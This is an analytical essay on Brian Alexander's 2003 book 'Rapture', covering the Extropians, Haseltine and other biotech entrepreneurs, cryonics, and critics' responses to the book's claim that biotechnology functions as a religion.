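# Brian Alexander's "Rapture" (2003) and its portrait of the Extropians and transhumanists

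## The book, its author and the people it follows

*Rapture: How Biotech Became the New Religion* (2003) is a book by the American journalist Brian Alexander about people who hope that biology will defeat ageing, and perhaps death. Alexander follows scientists and entrepreneurs in the biotechnology industry, as well as a loose fringe of futurists, many of them Californian, that includes a small movement called the Extropians. The two groups developed separately, but Alexander argues that they began to merge around the turn of the millennium.

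Alexander covered biotechnology as a contributing editor at *Wired*, but he also wrote about other subjects. According to the biographical entry *Alexander, Brian 1959- (Brian Robert Alexander)*, he toured the world's rain forests for his first book, *Green Cathedrals* (1995), and later wrote about sex for msnbc.com, which led to *America Unzipped* (2008). He also played a small part in the events that *Rapture* describes. In *Do You Believe in Science?*, the transhumanist columnist George Dvorsky (2004) credits Alexander's *Wired* cover story on human cloning with prompting congressional investigations and encouraging would-be cloners.

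Basic Books published the hardback in October 2003 and a paperback a year later. The paperback's new subtitle, *A Raucous Tour of Cloning, Transhumanism, and the New Era of Immortality*, dropped the reference to religion and added transhumanism. Both editions have 304 pages in the listings on Goodreads and the bookseller Better Read's site, which suggests that the text changed little, if at all. The publisher's 2003 pitch centred on one biotech executive, William Haseltine, as a "high priest of the new biotech religion", while its 2004 pitch offered a "Dickensian cast of characters" and gave much more room to their opponents.

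Apart from the book itself, reviews are the best guide to its contents, and the reviewers' backgrounds matter. Dvorsky was sympathetic to the futurists and gives them the most space. Ian Wilmut, who led the team that cloned Dolly the sheep, kept mostly to the science in Times Higher Education's *Stars and prizes of the regeneration game* (2004). The bioethicist Carl Elliott, in The American Prospect's review of *Rapture* (2003), enjoyed the eccentrics but worried about the money. Marvin Olasky, editor of a Christian magazine, quotes some of Alexander's more sceptical passages in WORLD's *Birth of the biotech religion*. Together with the publisher's two descriptions and Alexander's January 2004 interview with US News, these reviews are enough to reconstruct the book's outline, but not to determine how many pages it gives each person.

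Transhumanism is the view that people may and should use technology to go beyond their biological limits, and a posthuman is a being whose capacities far exceed those of any present human. Life extension means lengthening the healthy human lifespan, in its radical form without any fixed limit. Fight Aging!'s *An Interview With Brian Alexander* (2004) quotes Alexander telling US News that life extension "already exists" in laboratory animals, some of which had lived up to six times their natural span, and that it would reach people eventually, though not soon. Cryonics is the storage of a body or head at very low temperature after legal death, in the hope of later revival. Uploading means copying or moving a person's mind from the brain to a computer. Superintelligence is an intelligence far beyond the human level, and the Singularity is the point at which smarter-than-human intelligence makes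 change too fast and strange to foresee.

Alexander calls the two sides of the political quarrel bio-utopians and bio-Luddites. Bio-utopians expect biology and technology to solve most human problems. In the US News interview quoted in the biographical entry, he called them "optimists, mostly", and said some scientists in the book shared their faith in science, though he would not necessarily class those scientists as bio-utopians. Bio-Luddites, who range from religious conservatives to Greens, oppose human biotechnology.

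The Extropians began with a magazine. Max More, a philosopher who had moved to California from Britain, and Tom Bell, who wrote as Tom Morrow, published the first issue of *Extropy* in 1988. Bell coined the word as an opposite of entropy and More defined it, according to the Lifeboat Foundation's *The Principles of Extropy*. More (1997), in *Extropy Institute information*, uses it to mean the extent of a system's intelligence, order, vitality, variety, opportunity and "capacity for growth". The two men then founded the Extropy Institute, which ran a mailing list from 1991 and a series of Extro conferences from 1994. The institute's founding date is uncertain. Munk Debates' *Max More*, a speaker's biography, gives 1990, while the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005), in *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, gives 1992.

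### From Haldane to stem cells

Publishers Weekly calls *Rapture* a "roughly chronological narrative", though the book's first paragraph is set in the present, with the computer scientist Ralph Merkle conceding that freezing your corpse would have side effects. Dvorsky complains that the book gives only "several hurried pages" to anything before the twentieth century. Its key historical figure is the British biologist J. B. S. Haldane, whom Alexander calls "The Prophet".

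Haldane earned the title with a lecture to the Heretics, a Cambridge society, on 4 February 1923. In the printed version, *Daedalus; or, Science and the future* (1924), he argued that the centre of scientific interest had moved from physics and chemistry to biology, and that H. G. Wells, the obvious prophet of the day, was a generation out of date because he hadn't noticed. The most famous part is a spoof essay by "a rather stupid undergraduate" of 150 years later on how biology had changed history. The student explains that two scientists produced the first child grown outside the womb in 1951. They took an ovary from the victim of an aeroplane accident, kept it alive in fluid, fertilised its eggs and raised the embryos artificially. By 1968 France was producing 60,000 children a year this way, and in the student's own time fewer than 30 per cent of British children are "born of woman".

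Dvorsky quotes Alexander's verdict that Haldane is a hero for his "uncanny predictions of in vitro fertilization, gene therapy, and hormone therapy", and because "he gave biology power". Haldane's lecture does predict fertilisation outside the body. It also predicts hormone treatment, as Haldane expected chemists to isolate the ovarian substance whose failure brings on menopause and use it to prolong women's youth. The claim about gene therapy is harder to support. Haldane foresaw selective breeding, with a small and superior minority supplying the eggs and sperm for everyone's children. He made fun of the eugenicists of his time, but he thought that artificial wombs would achieve what they wanted.

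Haldane expected medicine to abolish disease and make death "a physiological event like sleep", after which people would mostly stop wanting an afterlife. The later enthusiasts who adopted his confidence in biology wanted immortality, which he had not offered.

Haldane described well how such ideas become respectable. He argued that every biological invention looks like a perversion at first and ends as a ritual that nobody questions. His example was milk. Drinking another animal's secretion ought to be disgusting, but people find it so natural that they object to milking cows by electricity. Alexander tells a similar story about cloning and life extension, though in 2003 it was not yet clear whether people would come to accept them.

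The book moves from Haldane to the early genetic researchers, and then to the "biomania" of the late twentieth century, a word the Publishers Weekly reviewer quotes from the book, when venture capitalists poured money into firms such as Genentech. Wilmut thought Alexander explained clearly how a new observation makes a field fashionable, other laboratories join in and funding follows, as happened with genome sequencing and again with stem cells. Wilmut added that only hindsight would show whether the extra effort was justified.

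The last part of the story covers the public fights over cloning and embryonic stem cells, which come from early embryos and can turn into any tissue. Alexander sympathized with the researchers but did not accept their promises without evidence. In a passage that Olasky quotes, he wrote that there was "very little evidence" that these cells would deliver the advertised miracles, "at least for now", and that biologists themselves had begun to fear a backlash.

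### Scientists, entrepreneurs and enthusiasts

Haseltine is the main character. He had been a professor at Harvard and was chief executive of Human Genome Sciences, a company that hoped to turn knowledge of human genes into drugs. The publisher calls him the father of "regenerative medicine", the attempt to repair or replace worn-out parts of the body. A reader on Goodreads recalls that Alexander traces Haseltine's ambition to change medicine to his mother's illness when he was a child. Alexander also gives special attention to Craig Venter, founder of Celera Genomics, which had raced the publicly funded project to sequence the human genome.

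The third of the leading entrepreneurs is Michael West, a former creationist who founded the company Geron and later ran Advanced Cell Technology. He is evidently the "former fundamentalist Christian" in the paperback's description. Geron's research grew out of the work of the biologist Leonard Hayflick, who showed in the 1960s that human cells in a dish divide only about 50 times before they degenerate. An enzyme called telomerase can rebuild the chromosome ends that shorten at each division. If the limit on cell division helps to cause ageing, an enzyme that lifts the limit might treat ageing, and a company could patent it. Elliott takes this part of the story from Stephen Hall's *Merchants of Immortality*, a more sober book that he reviewed alongside Alexander's. Geron's research could therefore attract both venture capitalists and people who want to live for ever.

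The oldest of the enthusiasts are FM-2030 and Robert Ettinger. FM-2030, born F. M. Esfandiary, taught in New York in the 1960s and used "transhuman" to mean a transitional human, someone whose technology and way of life already pointed towards the posthuman. He counted plastic surgery, constant travel and having no religion among the signs, though Bostrom remarks that nobody satisfactorily explained why surgery and travel should bring a person closer to posthumanity. Ettinger launched cryonics with his book *The Prospect of Immortality*. Max More and the artist Natasha Vita-More, who became president of the Extropy Institute, come next. Randolfe Wicker campaigned for human cloning, and Dvorsky names him and Haseltine as the two "heroes" who, in Alexander's account, spurred the others on.

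Several people in the book fit neither group neatly. John Sperling, the billionaire founder of the University of Phoenix, made large donations to Texas A&M biologists, who were to clone his dog Missy in return. Claude Vorilhon, founder of the Raelian religion, claimed to have learned from space aliens that the risen Jesus was a clone. Wallace Steinberg, a former pharmaceutical executive who died in 1995 at 61, is the most useful for Alexander's thesis. He wanted at least $1 billion in sales for his companies, and he wanted literally to live forever.

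### How far the two groups converged

Dvorsky, who summarises the book's thesis most fully, writes that for decades scientists were reluctant to talk openly about human genetic engineering or about stopping the decline that comes with age. Some feared for their funding and reputations, and others were too specialised to think about it. People outside the laboratories had less to lose, so they discussed these subjects openly and worked out how to use and promote technologies that did not yet exist. Then the mapping of the human genome and a better understanding of ageing made the subjects acceptable to discuss, and scientists and enthusiasts began attending the same conferences.

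Some evidence outside the book supports this. Marvin Minsky of MIT was the keynote speaker at the second Extro conference, in June 1995, as More advertised two years later. But Minsky worked on artificial intelligence, so we can learn little about biologists from his presence. *CGS Advocates for transhuman*, a page by critics of human cloning, names mainstream scientists more generally as participants in Extropian activities, but critics had a reason to stress the link because it embarrassed the scientists. The same page quotes More's 1999 keynote address, in which he proposed to end ageing by "genetic alterations, cellular manipulations, synthetic organs" and any other means necessary. Apart from the last item, a biotech company could have proposed the same methods to investors.

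People can share tools without sharing a goal, though, and Wilmut's review is awkward for Alexander's account. Wilmut, the scientist behind Dolly, had as much reason as any mainstream biologist to feel at home in this company. He says the book presents the quest for immortality as the common objective of all this research, and he rejects that objective. He supported treating disease and so lengthening healthy life "modestly", but he found the aim of immortality "plain silly" and thought freezing the dead pointless. He is one scientist, and a British one, writing about a book whose main characters are American entrepreneurs. Still, his reaction suggests that the merger Alexander saw involved a few founders and financiers and had got much less far among working researchers.

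The publisher's description of the paperback adds a different cause, describing the characters as "in part being united by the force of the opposition", meaning the alliance of conservative Republicans, the Christian right and Greens against human biotechnology. The two explanations are compatible, but they imply different futures for the groups. If scientific progress brought them together, more progress should bring them closer. If common enemies did, the groups could separate once the fights over cloning and stem cells died down.

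The book does not give the groups equal weight. The publisher, the biographical entry and Elliott all treat Haseltine as the central figure, and Wilmut singles him out together with Venter and West. Elliott thought Haseltine's central role gave Alexander a literary problem. He read *Rapture* as a successor to Ed Regis's *Great Mambo Chicken and the Transhuman Condition* (1990), a comic tour of an earlier generation of the same fringe, whose characters built rockets in their garages. He wrote that Haseltine "is too serious to play the comic role he has been assigned", and that Alexander therefore had to fill out the book with ideologues, motivational speakers and opportunists from the edges of life extension. That is a little unkind to the Extropians, who Dvorsky says are in the book because they kept certain ideas alive while scientists avoided them. The Publishers Weekly reviewer mentions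 them before anyone else, but as one of several "fringe groups" in a book that also covers "researchers at the core of the scientific establishment".

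## The Extropians and the advocates of life extension and cryonics

The Extropians share what the book, as quoted in the Publishers Weekly review, calls "a Heinleinian philosophy of betterment through technology", and they want to create a posthuman future. Robert Heinlein was an American science-fiction writer who admired self-reliant people and distrusted governments, and two of his novels are about very long life. In *Methuselah's Children*, serialised in 1941, a millionaire dying of old age in his forties leaves his fortune to a foundation for lengthening human life. The trustees can do little with nineteenth-century science, so they pay people with long-lived ancestors to have children together, and this produces families who live far longer than other people. Others come to believe, wrongly, that the families are hiding an artificial secret, and they develop a real rejuvenation therapy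 while looking for it. *Time Enough for Love* (1973) is about Lazarus Long, the oldest member of the families.

Alexander's comparison is fair. Both novels are on the draft *Extropian Principles reading list* that More (1997) posted for comment, though neither is among the ten books he put first. Those ten include Ayn Rand's *Atlas Shrugged*, Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation*, which introduced nanotechnology, and *Great Mambo Chicken*, the comic tour of the futurist fringe to which Elliott compared *Rapture*. More recommended this last book to newcomers even though it made fun of people much like them. The Extropians' politics were also Heinleinian. *The Tomorrow People*, McClellan's (1995) cover story for the *Observer*, described them as libertarians who wanted to live for ever and to privatise the oceans and the air.

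More and Vita-More, who are married, chose their surnames as adults to express their posthuman outlook, according to *Lives of the Immortalists* in The New Atlantis. Dvorsky calls them "cultural facilitators".

### More's seven principles

More first drafted his principles in the late 1980s and kept revising them. *Principles of Extropy* (More, 2003) lists seven. This is version 3.11, which he finished on 20 September 2003, less than three weeks before *Rapture* came out.

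| Principle | What More asks of a person |
| --- | --- |
| Perpetual Progress | Treat no limit on lifespan, intelligence or knowledge as permanent. Keep what works and change what could work better. |
| Self-Transformation | Keep improving your body, mind and character, through technology as well as study. Influence other people only by example and argument. |
| Practical Optimism | Expect to find solutions and start on them now, instead of waiting for God, the state or extraterrestrials. |
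| Intelligent Technology | Use science and technology as means to a better life, and to escape harmful traits that humans have inherited. |
| Open Society | Defend free speech, experiment and voluntary exchange. Oppose coercive control by rulers or experts. |
| Self-Direction | Decide for yourself how to change, or whether to change at all. Accept the consequences and leave others the same freedom. |
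| Rational Thinking | Accept no final authority, test your own beliefs and admit mistakes. |

Of the Extropian principles, only Intelligent Technology is mainly about technology. Much of the rest would suit a self-help book, and More's reading list includes Stephen Covey's *The 7 Habits of Highly Effective People*. Still, Alexander was right about the posthuman future. More describes present-day humans as a stage between "our animal heritage and our posthuman future", and thinks it absurd to accept natural limits on lifespan meekly.

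Self-Direction matters most for biotechnology. More wants people to resist anyone who tries to "impose their judgments of the safety and effectiveness" of methods for experimenting on oneself, which is roughly a drug regulator's job. Haseltine's company needed a regulator's approval before it could sell a drug, so an Extropian and a biotech executive could want the same drug but disagree about who should decide whether it is safe. More accepts that "careful and cautious development" of powerful technologies makes sense, but he also calls timidity ignoble and gives no rule for telling caution from timidity.

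A Goodreads reader recalls from the book that Extropians expect people "trapped by religious fear of the new" to fall behind. That sounds harsher than More, who tells his readers to respect people who would rather stay as they are. It could still accurately report what some Extropians told Alexander.

In a passage that Olasky quotes in WORLD, Alexander writes that even if the bio-utopians abolished disease and delivered immortality, there would "still be no posthuman future". People would wish they felt as good at 520 as they had at 350, and they would still hate each other. More could reply that he asks for better character as well as longer life, but he had less to offer on character. He could point to biologists with results in animals to support his hopes about ageing. To reduce hostility and the urge to dominate, he relied mostly on self-awareness, with some hope of chemical help for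 the brain later.

### The *Wired* article and Extro 4

Alexander was writing about the Extropians well before the book. His article "Don't Die, Stay Pretty" appeared in the January 2000 issue of *Wired*, which was on sale by December 1999. In a mailing-list post, *MEDIA: Wired Features Article*, Vita-More (1999) called it "a well written article" about the science and art of living longer, with coverage of the Extro 4 conference. The other people she named in it resemble an early cast for *Rapture*: More, several biologists who study ageing, Geron's chief scientist Calvin Harley, and Haseltine.

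Extro 4, a conference on life extension and genetic engineering, took place at the University of California, Berkeley, on 7 and 8 August 1999. Extropy Institute's *Conferences & Summits* gives the programme. Judith Campisi spoke on senescence, the state in which cells stop dividing, and Cynthia Kenyon on hormones that control ageing in a tiny roundworm. Roy Walford spoke on caloric restriction, the finding that some animals live longer on less food, and Harley on telomerase and stem cells. Vita-More presented "DNA Breakout! A Sensorial Mix", and another session covered how to explain transhumanism to outsiders.

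These speakers are better evidence for Alexander's convergence than Minsky's appearance in 1995, because they studied ageing for a living. Dvorsky gives much of the credit for the convergence to the mapping of the human genome, but scientists didn't announce the first draft until June 2000, ten months after Extro 4. The Extropians had been inviting people who worked on ageing since their first conference in 1994, which included a talk on hormones and ageing. Walford sat on a panel with Vita-More in 1995, though it was about art. The mapping of the genome may have made the subject more respectable, but it didn't start the meetings. A biologist could also describe her research on worms to the Extropians without accepting their philosophy.

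Haseltine is not on any of the institute's speaker lists from 1994 to 2004, although Alexander put him in the same article as the Extropians and later made him the central figure of the book. The publisher called him the Extropians' high priest. He may have met them elsewhere, but at these conferences they mixed with academic biologists and people from Geron rather than with him.

John Novak (1999) complained about the article in *Re: MEDIA: Wired Features Article*. He had bought the magazine because More and Vita-More were in it, and he found that a chart headed "Immortality Reality Check" made no sense. It gave people who would turn 40 the next year a total lifespan of 135 years, and people who would turn 30 only 130. That is backwards, since the younger group should get every treatment the older group gets, plus whatever comes later. The bars matched the caption, so it wasn't a misprint.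 The chart also contradicted the article, because its figures implied that a 30-year-old would die around 2100, while according to the text the limit on human lifespan would effectively disappear by 2099.

Novak thought the text was good without the chart. It covered telomeres, gene therapy, stem cells and artificial organs in little space. He guessed that the writer had to stay close to what people said in interviews, while whoever made the chart felt free to speculate. He also found the predictions rather pessimistic because they left out medical nanotechnology, which he expected to produce much bigger results by 2050.

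### Vita-More and the body as a canvas

*Wired* printed a full-page portrait of Vita-More opposite one of Jeanne Calment, the Frenchwoman who lived to 122, longer than anyone else on record. Vita-More was delighted and said she planned to live indefinitely. The New Atlantis, drawing on Mark O'Connell's later book about transhumanists, says that an ectopic pregnancy in her early thirties made her confront her own mortality.

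Vita-More quoted a passage from Alexander's article that explains her idea of the "body as canvas". Researchers were learning to grow cells on a frame, so that the tissue took the frame's shape. A company growing an ear this way would want a normal one, but Vita-More wanted to choose the frame. Alexander reasoned that if stem cells will grow into the shape of any frame, people could have forms "never seen on any creature before", including mixtures of living and artificial parts. Ideas of beauty might change as a result, and he suggested that Vita-More would live to see the body overtake other forms of art.

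"Primo Posthuman" was her design for a whole body on this principle. Griffis's *Do You Have the Human V.2.0 Upgrade?*, a short notice for the art site Rhizome, describes it as a plan for people to live for ever "while looking like super-models". Vita-More meant to combine biotechnology, nanotechnology and information technology, and her website explained the improvements, including a more environmentally friendly digestive system, with diagrams that reminded Griffis of car advertisements. Griffis felt obliged to tell readers that it wasn't satire. Nobody could build such a body, but the design shows that most of what Vita-More wanted went beyond curing disease.

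### Ralph Merkle and cryonics

The first line of *Rapture*, reproduced on the bookselling site Biblio, describes Merkle's frozen corpse going into the liquid nitrogen "like a Krispy Kreme into a cup of Kona", comparing it to a doughnut dipped in coffee. Merkle helped invent public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange secret messages without first sharing a key. By this time he worked on nanotechnology, which to him meant building machines molecule by molecule.

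The scene may be the fifth conference on extreme life extension held by Alcor, a cryonics organisation in Arizona. Foresight Institute's *Extreme Life Extension Conference* lists Merkle as chair and places the event in Newport Beach, California, on 16 and 17 November 2002. About 200 people attended, according to Semiconductor Digest's *Cryonics conference brings out nanotech's extreme optimists* (2002). The timing fits, since the book came out eleven months later. But the opening line doesn't name the event, and Merkle had already told a nanotechnology conference about his plans in 2000.

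The joke about the doughnut contains a concession, because Merkle never thought that freezing was harmless. *A very cool way to raise the dead* (Mullins, 2000) describes how ice crystals pierce the cell membranes and water leaves the cells, so their internal scaffolding collapses and the remaining fluid becomes too concentrated for them to work. Alcor tried to limit this damage by injecting an anticoagulant, keeping the heart pumping with a mechanical thumper and cooling the body quickly to 5°C. It then replaced the blood with antifreeze and lowered the body into liquid nitrogen. Even so, Alcor accepted that no existing technology could revive anyone.

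Merkle expected future molecular machines to enter the frozen tissue and repair it, much as the molecules in living cells already repair some damage. The machines would also have to fix whatever had killed the patient. Alcor charged $120,000 to freeze a whole body and $50,000 to freeze only the head, on the theory that doctors could one day clone the rest.

Merkle admitted that nobody could explain consciousness, but he thought that the person who woke up would probably be him if his memories survived. Many scientists believe that long-term memories lie at least partly in the pattern of connections between neurons, so his case depends on whether enough of that pattern survives for a machine to work out the original. Merkle was a cryptographer, and at the first Extro conference he had given a talk called "Cryonics, Cryptography, and Maximum Likelihood Estimation", which likened a damaged brain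 to a scrambled message that a good enough codebreaker might recover.

In his Times Higher Education review, Wilmut objected that cells begin to degenerate within minutes of death and that there was no procedure for storing small pieces of tissue, "let alone a complete head".

Merkle knew about the decay, and one of his greatest fears was dying in a foreign hotel room and lying there for three days. He answered that cold slows the decay, since doctors had revived people an hour after they drowned in cold water. Cooling helps only if Alcor's team arrives quickly, and it works best if somebody calls them before the patient dies.

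Wilmut's point about storage was stronger. Clinics could freeze sperm and, more recently, eggs, and researchers had some promising results with rat livers, but organs tended to crack when frozen for long periods. Kurzweil (2002), in *The Alcor Conference on Extreme Life Extension*, reports a small advance by Greg Fahy, who worked on preserving organs for transplant. Fahy said he could now fill whole kidneys with protective chemicals at concentrations that used to be fatal, with little or no injury. This is a step towards storing a kidney, which is much simpler than a brain.

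Wilmut and Merkle were partly addressing different questions. Wilmut gave strong reasons to doubt that a frozen head would work once thawed, but Merkle needed only enough surviving structure for a machine to rebuild it, and nobody knew whether freezing left enough. His position is therefore hard to refute, but it relies on a machine that nobody has built to solve every difficulty. Robert Freitas, his colleague at the nanotechnology company Zyvex, told Semiconductor Digest that medical nanorobots were "at least 10 to 20 years away". Engineers would first have to learn to assemble parts atom by atom, and then to make the robots in huge numbers.

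Merkle also argued, more simply, that the dead have nothing to lose. Drexler, another Alcor client, disliked this argument. Kurzweil reports that Drexler chided cryonics supporters at the 2002 conference for saying that a small chance was better than none, because he thought the prospects of revival were good enough to defend directly. Another problem with the argument is that customers pay while they are alive, in Merkle's case through life insurance. The organisation then has to outlast them. The Cryonics Society of California froze several people in the 1960s but could not look after them and lost them all.

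### Michael West among the Extropians

More, a philosopher, and West, a biotech executive, approached the audience at the Alcor conference differently, according to Kurzweil's summaries of their talks. More recalled his culture shock on moving from England to Southern California and asked how much worse it would be to wake up in a distant future. He wanted people who had arranged to be frozen to start preparing psychologically. West gave a history of research on ageing cells. Egg and sperm cells belong to a line that has kept dividing for billions of years thanks to the enzyme telomerase, and West hoped that gene therapy could bring it to the rest of the body. Some animal experiments had produced more cancer, but he was confident of solving that problem.

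Fifteen months later West was on the programme of the Vital Progress Summit, which the Extropy Institute ran online from 15 to 29 February 2004 to protest against *Beyond Therapy*, a report from President Bush's bioethics council. The organisers also objected to opponents' use of the precautionary principle, the idea that society should hold back a technology until its supporters have shown it to be safe. Extropy Institute's *Artists for Smart Biotechnology! Press Release* (2004) describes the plan: keynote participants would write statements for others to debate, and the institute would then publish a "ProActionary Statement" in reply. It lists 13 keynote participants, including West, Walford, Minsky, More and Vita-More.

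West's appearance at the summit is the best evidence for Alexander's thesis outside his book, because it came after publication and because West ran a company. It shows that a biotech chief executive was willing to appear under the Extropians' name, but not that he wanted a posthuman future. His company worked on therapeutic cloning, which means making cloned embryos as a source of cells for treatment, so he had a direct business interest in opposing restrictions on it. The summit therefore fits the publisher's explanation, a common enemy, at least as well as it fits Dvorsky's. West's history at Geron also made him one of the executives most likely to attend.

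### Life extension and cryonics since

The advocates disagreed about how to defeat ageing and how soon. Aubrey de Grey, a Cambridge researcher who spoke at the Alcor conference, wanted $100 million for an institute that would find ways to remove the damage that slowly builds up in the body, before it causes disease. Kurzweil told the same audience to stay healthy until biotechnology matured, within 20 years, and then for another ten years, until nanotechnology and artificial intelligence took over.

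Alexander was more careful. He told US News that life extension in people "will eventually be done", a forecast quoted by Fight Aging!. He gave no date, so the forecast is hard to prove wrong. The long-lived laboratory animals he had in mind were almost certainly roundworms like Kenyon's, which normally live for two or three weeks, and success in worms is little guide to when a treatment will work in people.

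As of December 2026, nobody has demonstrated a treatment that raises the maximum human lifespan, and Calment's record still stands. Kurzweil's 20 years ended in 2022. Cryonics has not revived anyone. By the time O'Connell met More for *To Be a Machine*, More was running the cryonics organization Alcor, according to VICE's *February's Best Books, Gadgets, and VR Systems*, and its lobby had a children's book called *Death Is Wrong*.

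## Is biotechnology a religion? The book's central comparison and its critics

Alexander means the comparison in his subtitle literally at least once, when he writes on page 247 that the true believers "deny their faith is a religion but it is". The philosopher Patrick Hopkins quotes this sentence in *Transcending the Animal* (2005), the most direct reply to the book. He complains that Alexander never defines religion, and that Alexander's evidence seems to be that enthusiasts use words like "immortality" and dream of eternal life.

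There is more of an argument than that. The passages that Hopkins and the reviewers quote, together with the US News interview of January 2004, suggest three premises:

1. Bio-utopians share a faith that science can answer most human problems.
2. They expect science to release them from ageing and death, which is the "rapture" of the title.
3. They form a community with a prophet (Haldane), believers, and opponents who condemn them.

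The conclusion is that they have a religion, whatever they call it. The order and wording of these steps are a reconstruction, and Alexander's own argument may differ.

### Faith in science

In the interview quoted in his biographical entry, Alexander called belief in the power of science and technology "the uniting thread" among bio-utopians. He said they "truly believe" that science holds the answers to "some, if not most, human problems".

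Believing that science can solve some human problems is weak evidence of a religion. Anyone who has chosen to be vaccinated believes this, and so do some of the book's more conventional scientists, so the belief can't set bio-utopians apart.

Belief in biotechnology would look more like religious faith if people staked their lives on it, and a few did. *On our way to the technorapture* (Williams, 1999) describes a couple who had no interest in exercise or cryonics and planned to eat all the red meat they wanted. They would be surprised if science had not made ageing irrelevant within 25 years, a period that ended in 2024. Cryonics customers are more cautious, because they pay to be frozen in case science doesn't solve ageing in their lifetimes.

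More also treated his creed as something to revise, and he numbered the versions, which churches don't usually do when they revise theirs. Hughes (2002) recounts in *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0* that in 2000 More expanded his five principles to seven and replaced "Spontaneous Order", his case for markets without a state, with the milder "Open Society".

### Release from death

The second premise is much stronger. In a passage that WORLD quotes, Alexander asks what people who don't believe in God or heaven are supposed to do when they think about death. Richard Cutler, a scientist at the National Institute on Aging, answered him, "If you are not religious, then you see biotech as a hope". The alternative, he said, was to sit in a French café "feeling depressed and drinking absinthe". On this view, biotechnology gives unbelievers the kind of hope that believers get from religion.

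The bioethicist Leigh Turner cited Alexander's book and made the same case more soberly in *Biotechnology as religion* (2004), published in *Nature Biotechnology*. He argues that many religions teach their followers that death is not the end, because the soul crosses into another world and the body is either rebuilt or no longer needed. This eases the fear of death and of losing other people. Some enthusiasts get the same comfort from stem cells, artificial organs and telomerase, but they expect their eternity on earth. Turner calls biotechnology a "surrogate" religion for these people.

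Turner worried that people buy expensive anti-ageing products that do nothing, and that patients and their families expect treatments that are not coming. He wanted debunkers and sceptics to challenge the new faith. But a worthless cream does the same harm whether or not the buyer's belief in it is religious, so these harms are a reason to check the claims but little evidence of the kind of belief behind them.

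The campaign group GMWatch reprinted Turner's essay in *Biotechnology as religion* (2004), with a preface attacking scientists who promote genetically modified crops, including three who had written of biotechnology's "seemingly limitless potential". The essay is about ageing and death and doesn't discuss crops.

More had answered a similar charge before *Rapture* came out. In the online magazine *Feed*, the writer Erik Davis had described a "utopian transhuman paradise" and accused Extropians of an "almost adolescent hatred of limitations". *Feed* cut most of More's reply, so he posted the full text to the Extropians' mailing list in December 2000. In *Transhumanists vs. Mysterians on The Posthuman Condition*, More (2000) wrote that "Extropians do not expect a paradise". He argued that paradise and perfection belonged to religious myths, and called paradise "an old myth for those weary of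 living". He said Extropians wanted continual progress and expected some conflict and struggle to continue.

This answers part of Alexander's case. His joke that people aged 520 will still hate each other is aimed at a promise of harmony, and More had already said that he made no such promise. But in the same reply, More lists "extending our years of vital life indefinitely" among the movement's aims. Turner's argument requires only that transhumanists count on being alive in the year 3000, even if they expect people to still be quarrelling then. In a later essay, *The Philosophy of Transhumanism*, More accepts that transhumanism can serve some of the functions of a religion, though without faith or a higher power. This is close to what Turner meant by a surrogate, though Turner disapproved of it.

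Wilmut called immortality "plain silly", which is a better objection to the word "biotech" in the subtitle. If the man who led the cloning of Dolly did not share the faith, it belongs to some of the field's enthusiasts rather than to the field itself.

### A prophet, believers and opponents

The third premise rests largely on vocabulary. Alexander calls Haldane "The Prophet". The publisher used similar language, mentioning a woman who hopes for "a new spiritual age" in its description of the hardback and calling the biotech agenda "both salvation and heresy" in that of the paperback. Hopkins replies that people also talk about the high priests of rock and roll and the gospel of low-carb eating, and that if passion is enough to make a religion, we can't tell a Christian from a Red Sox fan. He adds that for centuries only religions talked about life after death, so anyone who takes up the subject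 will borrow their words.

Hopkins finds his best example in *Rapture* itself. On page 254 Alexander quotes the science-fiction writer Gregory Benford, who calls the project "the first rational solution to death" and says it is nontheological, but then calls the destiny ahead "the techno rapture". Hopkins thinks the quotation undercuts Alexander's comparison, but Benford's use of a theological word could equally support it. Benford may not have been entirely serious, though. Williams reported in 1999 that "the technorapture" was the Extropians' own joke about how strange life would be by the 2030s.

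Having opponents proves very little, since every political movement has them. Hopkins expected religious critics to call transhumanism a false religion, as they had called Marxism one. The label would then come from rivals with a reason to use it.

George Dvorsky's complaints about the book's account of history also bear on this premise. He wanted a whole chapter on the centuries before Haldane, including the Enlightenment and the French philosopher Condorcet. In a book published in 1795, the year after he died, Condorcet asked whether death might one day result only from accidents or a slow decay of the vital powers, so that the human lifespan would have "no assignable limit". Max More quotes the passage and points out that Condorcet did not mention supernatural forces. Condorcet's book appeared 128 years before Haldane's lecture and went further, since Haldane never offered immortality.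 The hope of living indefinitely therefore has a secular history older than Haldane, which makes him look less like its founding prophet.

Dvorsky also says that the book ignores Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a Jesuit who combined religious ideals with materialism, and that many transhumanists first encountered the movement's outlook in his writing. Discussing him would have helped Alexander's comparison of biotechnology to religion by showing that a Jesuit was among the movement's sources.

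Dvorsky also missed the World Transhumanist Association, which Nick Bostrom organised in 1997 for people who shared the Extropians' hopes but not necessarily their politics. Hughes, a transhumanist who wanted the movement to be more democratic, explains how the two groups differed. In a poll of the Extropians' mailing list in early 2002, 56 per cent called themselves libertarians or anarchists, and the magazine *Extropy* had published an essay on law produced privately, without a state. The association backed no party. Its official FAQ suggested that if only the rich could afford genetic enhancement, a society might raise taxes and provide it through social security. Its declaration warned that advanced technology might wipe out intelligent life, a danger that Hughes says most Extropians dismissed. The declaration also committed members to the well-being of all sentient beings, whereas the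 Extropians began with the individual.

Political variety doesn't rule out a religion, since large churches have it too. The association's treatment of the Raelians is stronger evidence against the comparison. The Raelians, who follow Claude Vorilhon, are the only group in *Rapture* that openly calls itself a religion. According to Hughes, the association voted in early 2002 to designate UFO cults and the Raelians "not transhumanist". One could answer that churches also denounce heretics, but by that reasoning almost anything the association did would count as proof that it was a religion.

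The Extropians had some of the trappings of a sect, though these also sound a lot like the customs of a student society. According to The New Republic's *Inside the Tech Industry's Obsession With Immortality*, they had their own handshake, called their parties "Extropaganzas" and referred to themselves as Very Extropian Persons. Hughes says most self-described Extropians had never met another one and took part only by email.

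### What counts as a religion

Hopkins makes his own comparison, starting from the view that humans are clever animals who live, reproduce and die with no larger purpose. A few people are content with this condition. Others are unhappy with it, and they learn to cope, hope the view is wrong, or work to get beyond the condition. Cutler's absinthe drinker is coping, though badly, while Christians and transhumanists are working to get beyond the condition, Christians through faith, obedience and practices such as prayer, and transhumanists through technology. In this respect transhumanism is closer to religion than to secular humanism, though Hopkins still concludes that it isn't best understood as a religion.

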